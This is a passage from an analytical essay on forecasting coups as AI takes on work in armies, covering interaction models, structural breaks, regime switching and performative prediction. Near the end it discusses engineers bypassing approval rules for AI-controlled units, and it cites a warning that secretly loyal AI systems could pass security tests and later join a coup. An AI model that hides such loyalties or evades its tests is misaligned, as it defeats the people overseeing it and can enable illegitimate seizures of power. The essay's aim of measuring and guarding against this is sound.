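| 0.60 (AI replaces a plotter's helper) | 5 | – | – | No |
| 0.60, and machines deter revolution | 2 | 49% | 51% | Yes |

The last two rows have the same γ. A leader who has to satisfy five groups can't pay enough to be safe, but one with machines to hold off a revolution can drop three of the groups and buy the loyalty of the one that remains. So technology that makes coups easier need not make them more common if it also lets leaders share power less widely. A regression on past coups could not have shown this.

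But someone has to choose the row, and data on the cabinets of 1960–2004 can't show how far AI will raise or lower γ or how many soldiers a machine can replace. Those numbers would have to come from studying the technology and the armies that buy it.

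## How can a forecast allow for coefficients that depend on AI adoption?

A forecaster can give AI a place in an ordinary coup model by adding two terms:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + βx + δA + φAx

Here p is the yearly chance of a coup attempt, x is a predictor such as a recession the year before, and A measures AI adoption in the security forces, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. (δ meant something else in the model of African cabinets.) The intercept is now α + δA, so δ shifts the general level of risk as A rises. The coefficient on x is now β + φA, so φ changes how much a recession matters. The parameters change linearly with A, which is about the simplest version of Lucas's θ(λ).

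With the earlier invented values, α = −3.2 and β = 0.7, the coup risk without AI is 3.9 percent in an ordinary year and 7.6 percent after a recession. If δ is 1.5 and φ is −0.7, full adoption raises both figures to 15.4 percent, and recessions no longer help predict coups.

### Why past data can't supply δ and φ

If A is zero in every country and year on record, then δA and φAx are zero too, whatever δ and φ are. A model with δ set at 1.5 will therefore fit the past as well as one with δ set at −1.5, and more data in which A is zero can't show which value is right. A Bayesian whose initial beliefs about δ and φ are independent of those about the model's other coefficients will finish with the same beliefs about δ and φ.

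Data from states with only a little AI adoption hardly help to estimate δ. Suppose a forecaster has 5,000 country-years with a 4 percent risk of a coup attempt, half with A at 0 and half with A at 0.05. The standard error of δ is then about 2.9. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, the data would be compatible with full adoption dividing or multiplying the odds of a coup attempt by nearly 300. The assumption that the effect follows a straight line may also be wrong, since the first 5 percent of adoption might cover paperwork and the last 5 percent the presidential guard.

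So the values have to come from theory, analogy or judgment. The p^n model, in which a plotter needs n people who each agree with probability p, shows how much theory can provide. Suppose the risk of an attempt is proportional to S, the chance of success, and AI replaces a share A of the n₀ people a plotter used to need. With a and b as in that model, and k a constant,

ln(risk) = k + n₀(1 − A)(a − b · growth)

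Multiplying out the brackets gives −n₀b as the coefficient on growth and +n₀b as the coefficient on A times growth. In other words, φ = −β. A forecaster who trusts this model can therefore get φ from the old data. (The formula uses the logarithm of the risk instead of the log-odds, but the two are nearly the same when the risk is small.)

δ is harder, because it equals −n₀a and the old data can't separate n₀a from k. With five people who are each willing with probability 0.6, δ is 2.6, and full replacement multiplies the risk by 13. If each is willing with probability 0.8, δ is 1.1 and the risk only triples. The theory also assumes machines that always obey the plotter. It says nothing about AI surveillance, which would need its own measure of adoption and its own δ.

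The analogies give δ opposite signs. Choulis and colleagues found that coup risk is about half as high in armies with many armoured vehicles, which would suggest a δ of about −0.7. Replacing three of five cooperators in the p^n model suggests about +1.5. The second figure seems the better guide to AI that replaces soldiers, because tanks still have crews, but no coup data support it.

### Shorter windows and drifting coefficients

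Discarding old data, as forecasters often do when they suspect that a relation has changed, can make forecasts worse. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show why in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. A model fitted only to the years since a change avoids bias from the old relation, but its estimates are noisier because it has fewer cases. In their linear model, the best forecasts use more of the old data when the change was small, little time has passed since, or the outcome has become noisier.

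Suppose forty countries had a coup risk of 4 percent a year until two years ago, when the risk rose. A forecaster can estimate the new risk from the 80 country-years since then, or add the 720 from the eighteen years before:

| New risk | Typical error, new data only | Typical error, old and new data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 12 percent | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |

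Data from before a change in the coefficients improve a forecast if the change was small and badly mislead it if the change was large. When nobody knows the change's size or date, Pesaran and Timmermann suggest averaging the forecasts of models fitted to different lengths of past data. But they assume that no further change occurs during the forecast period. If every army in the data still relies on people, the last ten years of data are no more informative about AI soldiers than the last fifty.

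Another option is to let coefficients take a small random step each year, as in Cooley and Prescott's method. Hardy and Korobilis (2025), in *Learning from crises*, warn that such coefficients may adapt too slowly to abrupt shifts like the financial crisis of 2007–09. If a model each year closes a tenth of the gap between its coefficient and the true one, 59 percent of the gap remains five years after a sudden change. Hardy and Korobilis also found that in models with many coefficients, the usual safeguards against fitting noise keep most of the coefficients almost constant.

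The range of uncertainty is also based on how much the intercept moved in the past, so it will be too narrow if AI moves the intercept more. For example, if the intercept's yearly steps have a standard deviation of 0.1, its 95 percent range after ten years multiplies the odds of a coup by between 0.54 and 1.86.

Hardy and Korobilis replace the random steps with measured ones:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + γ · Z(t−1)

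Z is a list of observed conditions, such as financial stress or business expectations, and γ determines how far each one moves the coefficients. Adding up the steps gives θ(t) = θ + γ · C(t), where C is the running total of Z. Multiplying θ(t) by a predictor x produces a term γ · C · x, which has the same form as φAx. If Z were each year's new AI adoption, C would be A.

Their model forecast the US and euro-area economies better than the standard model with drifting coefficients, especially in turbulent periods. This partly supports tying coefficients to a measured cause. But they could estimate γ because financial stress had risen and fallen many times in their data, and a coup forecaster has no such history of AI adoption.

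### Models that switch between regimes

Some changes are jumps between a few recurring states. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, illustrates the standard model of such jumps with the US economy, which is either in expansion or in recession. Growth averages 4.5 percent a year in expansions, and a quarter of expansion is followed by another 95 percent of the time. The forecaster uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each regime from growth, since the regime itself is not observed. Hamilton gets similar parameters whether he uses official recession dates or only the growth figures.

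A coup forecaster might assume a calm regime with a 2 percent yearly risk and a turbulent one with 8 percent, each with a 90 percent chance of lasting another year. If the forecaster is 70 percent sure that this year is calm, the chance that next year is calm is

0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.66

and the forecast is 0.66 · 2 + 0.34 · 8, or about 4 percent. Whatever the evidence, the forecast stays between 2 and 8 percent. If AI raised the true risk to 20 percent, the model would interpret the extra coups as turbulence and forecast at most 8 until somebody refitted it.

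Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, allow for regimes that have not occurred before. They treat the coefficients of each past regime as draws from a common distribution, estimate that distribution, and draw the coefficients of future regimes from it. Hamilton's model is the special case with a fixed set of possible regimes. If a forecaster wrongly assumes that old regimes recur, the estimates will stay wrong even with unlimited data. In forecasts of US Treasury bill rates, their method beat methods that ignored breaks, particularly over long horizons.

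Applied to coups, this method would at least widen the forecast to allow for a break. If a break has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 40 percent. The method would still estimate the size of that break from earlier ones. Suppose past breaks changed the log-odds of a coup by amounts averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only about one break in 1,500 would then raise the odds fivefold or more. A forecaster who thinks AI differs from anything in the record would have to widen the distribution by hand, using their own judgment about AI.

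### Borrowing from other countries

Once some armies have adopted AI, a forecaster can use their experience to improve estimates for others. Partial pooling does this by combining a country's own estimate with the average for all adopters:

pooled δ = w · (own δ) + (1 − w) · (average δ), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the country's own estimate, and τ measures how much the true effect varies between countries. Suppose one country's estimate of δ is 1.5 with a standard error of 1, the average is 0.4, and τ is 0.5. Then w is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 0.62. Most of the weight goes to the average because the country's own data are noisy.

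Pooling data across countries can't help with the first adopters, and it may mislead about later ones. If rich democracies automate first and have no coups, pooling will make AI look safe for countries where officers have overthrown several governments. If adopters buy from the same developer, one new release could also change coup risk in all of them at once, before forecasters could use what happened in one country to update their forecasts for the others.

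Another approach is to look for relations that have already held across different settings. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn Haavelmo's idea of autonomy into a statistical procedure. The researcher divides the data into environments, for example Africa during the Cold War, Latin America in the same years, and both regions afterwards. The researcher then tests, for every possible set of predictors, whether the outcome depends on them in the same way in all environments, and keeps only the predictors that appear in every set that passes.

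Suppose only two sets of predictors pass, unrest with growth and unrest with military pay. The procedure keeps unrest because it is in both sets. If the procedure's assumptions hold, it rarely keeps a predictor that has no direct effect on the outcome.

Coups are so rare that the tests would reject few sets. Sets with no predictors in common would then pass, so the procedure would keep none. That result wouldn't overstate the evidence, but a forecaster can't use it. The procedure also assumes that the predictors affect the outcome in the same way in every environment, even though their values differ. One environment may have more recessions than another, but a recession has to affect officers in the same way in both. AI that replaces officers breaks this assumption. A relation that held from Ghana to Argentina may well survive a change in income or political regime, but all those armies consisted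 of people, so their records can't show whether it would survive the replacement of officers by AI.

Adding A to the predictors would solve this in principle, because the outcome might depend on x and A together in a stable way. But to estimate that relationship, the researcher would need data from environments with different levels of A, which are the data they still lack.

### Forecasting from recent events alone

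If coefficients on growth and income are unreliable, a forecaster could leave them out. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, argue that the most reliable forecasts of armed conflict often come from autoregressive models, which predict an outcome using only its own recent past. They used random forests, retrained every year from 2018 to 2024, to predict monthly conflict deaths one month ahead in about 50 countries. One version used deaths in the previous six months and the previous year. Another added income, political regime, population and ethnic diversity.

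The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.572 without the added predictors and 0.571 with them. A third version, without the monthly death counts, had an error of 0.742. Its most important input was still the previous year's conflict, so a model with only social and economic conditions would probably have done even worse. Results were similar for forecasts three and six months ahead. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which forecasts conflict deaths with a different kind of model, also found that slow-moving conditions add little once the model accounts for recent violence and spillovers from neighbours.

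*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* uses two decades of detailed local data from Colombia and Indonesia. The best forecasts used histories of several types of violence, but rich social and economic data worked almost as well. Economic predictors may therefore do poorly in national models partly because national figures are coarse. Even the models built on local data predicted new outbreaks poorly.

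An autoregressive model has an advantage when the relationships between variables are changing, because it responds to new violence whatever its cause. But its coefficient also depends on people's choices, including those of officers encouraged by an earlier coup. If AI let coup leaders replace those officers, the coefficient on past coups could fall too.

The larger problem is a country's first event. In the simplest autoregressive model,

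y(t) = ρ · y(t−1) + error

If y has been zero for fifty years, the forecast is zero whatever the value of ρ. Adding an intercept gives every country without past coups the same small risk, whether four hundred officers share control of its army or one official controls it through AI. The first onset matters most for AI-enabled coups in stable states, and Chadefaux and Schincariol acknowledge that past outcomes provide no signal about first onsets. They studied only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths, and they suggest combining their approach with slower-moving predictors for other countries.

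### Reporting the multiplier

A forecaster who can't estimate the effect of AI can still work out how large it would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a stable country has a modelled coup risk of 0.2 percent a year, and AI multiplies that risk by M. In the interaction model, M is roughly e^(δA + φAx).

Suppose M could be anywhere from 0.3 to 5. The p^n model with five people and p = 0.6 gives these limits a concrete meaning. If surveillance exposes a little over a fifth of a plotter's approaches, M is 0.3. If AI does the work of three of the five people, M is 4.6. Suppose also that a government has decided to review its safeguards whenever the risk reaches 0.5 percent:

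| Multiplier (M) | Forecast for the year | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 percent | No |
| 1 | 0.2 percent | No |
| 2.5 | 0.5 percent | Yes, just |
| 5 | 1 percent | Yes |

In the p^n model, replacing one person multiplies the risk by 1.7 and replacing two multiplies it by 2.8. Whether the multiplier M passes the alarm threshold of 2.5 therefore depends on whether AI could do the work of two of the people a plotter needs. Officers and engineers can discuss that question without knowing any statistics. They can also consider offsetting effects, such as surveillance. If surveillance exposed a fifth of approaches to the remaining three people, M would fall from 2.8 to 1.4.

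A single adjusted forecast would hide the forecaster's uncertainty about the multiplier, M. A forecaster who thinks that values of 0.3, 1 and 5 are equally likely gets an average of 2.1 and a forecast of 0.42 percent. That is below the threshold, although the forecaster believes there is a one-in-three chance that the true risk is 1 percent. Another forecaster who is certain that M is 2.1 publishes the same 0.42 percent. A reader could not tell from the forecasts that the two disagree about the chance that the risk is above the threshold, which matters for choosing safeguards.

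Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, argues more generally that understanding how one input changes a prediction can be more useful than having the model with the best overall fit. Stating assumptions openly also helps people find out whether they disagree about the facts or about what they want. In coup forecasting, one official may doubt that M could reach 2.5, while another accepts that it could but thinks a 0.5 percent risk is too small to act on.

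The multiplier needed to set off the alarm also varies between countries. It is 10 where the modelled risk is 0.05 percent and 1.25 where it is 0.4 percent. A forecaster could publish the multiplier for every country and let readers apply their own view of how much AI changes the risk.

The modelled risk is also uncertain, especially in countries that have never had a coup. If it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, the range of forecasts widens to between 0.03 and 2 percent. The multiplier M may also differ between good and bad years. For example, cutting the number of required cooperators from five to two multiplies the risk by 4.6 in an ordinary year but by 2.9 in a recession, so a careful forecaster would report M for both.

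### What to measure before anyone attempts a coup

A forecaster can't test for a structural break until coup attempts occur, but the rules for using force can change years earlier. The forecaster could record these rules every year and revise M when they change.

The most useful figure is probably the number of people who must approve the use of force. It is close to n, but the official number can be too high. Suppose AI-controlled units in the capital need approval from four commanders, but two engineers can remove that requirement by rewriting the units' instructions. A plotter then needs only the engineers. So a forecaster should count the smallest group that could get the units to act by any route, which requires knowing who can change the systems' instructions, install updates or edit the list of approvers.

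A second supplier raises this count only if the plotter needs both suppliers' systems, in which case the engineers' route takes four people instead of two. Two suppliers that build on the same AI model may share its flaws, so a forecaster shouldn't automatically count them as independent.

Forethought recommends that no one person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A forecaster could therefore record the share of military AI under the largest single command. Forethought also wants auditors to look for secret loyalties in AI models, their training data and the code that trains them. A forecaster could also record whether independent auditors have had access to the models, data and code.

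It is easier to test whether AI systems would join a coup than whether officers would. Few colonels would answer honestly if a researcher asked them, but a tester can give an AI system a thousand mock orders. If it refuses all of them, the chance that it would obey another order of the same kind is probably below 0.3 percent. But a real plotter may find a different kind of order, and Forethought warns that secretly loyal systems could pass security tests and still take part in a coup later.

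Many governments will keep such information secret, perhaps especially those with few checks on their leader. If so, a forecaster who filled the gaps with the average of the countries that report would underestimate M where it is highest. These measures show how far A has moved and in which direction it probably pushes the risk, but the forecaster still has to assume δ, the size of the effect.

### Forecasts that leaders read

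A published forecast can change the risk it describes. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction and studied what happens when forecasters keep refitting a model to outcomes that their own forecasts have influenced. Suppose a country's coup risk would be 4 percent without a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads its leader to take precautions that lower the risk by half a point:

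actual risk = 4 − 0.5 · forecast

If the forecaster publishes 4 percent, the actual risk falls to 2. If the forecaster then publishes 2, the leader relaxes and the risk rises to 3. With further corrections, the forecast settles at about 2.7 percent, where it is accurate because it already allows for the reaction. If the leader reacted three times as strongly, the forecasts would never settle, because publishing 4 would bring the risk down to zero and publishing zero would bring it back to 4. Perdomo and colleagues showed more generally that, under certain conditions, refitting settles if the reaction is weak enough.

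A leader might also react to an alarming forecast by purging officers, and so provoke the coup. Officers might read the forecast too, and since they tend to back whoever they expect to win, a high estimate of the risk could persuade some that the government is about to fall.

Chadefaux and Schincariol think autoregressive models suffer less from such reactions, because recent violence is hard to conceal and a forecast based on it doesn't point to any particular policy. Measures of who controls military AI, by contrast, point to a remedy, such as requiring more approvals, but a leader can fake it by appointing relatives as approvers. Once governments know that forecasters count approvers, the count will become less informative, so forecasters would also need to check whether each approver could refuse without losing the job.

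Gleditsch suggests treating decisions as part of the forecast, since the outcome depends on them. A forecaster could publish one risk for a presidential guard whose AI systems obey a single official and another for a guard that needs four independent approvals. This makes the forecast more useful to a government, but harder to check afterwards. If the government reads the higher figure, adds the approvals and no coup follows, the warning looks like a false alarm. A forecaster who then refits the model without recording the new approvals will conclude that AI-controlled guards are safe.
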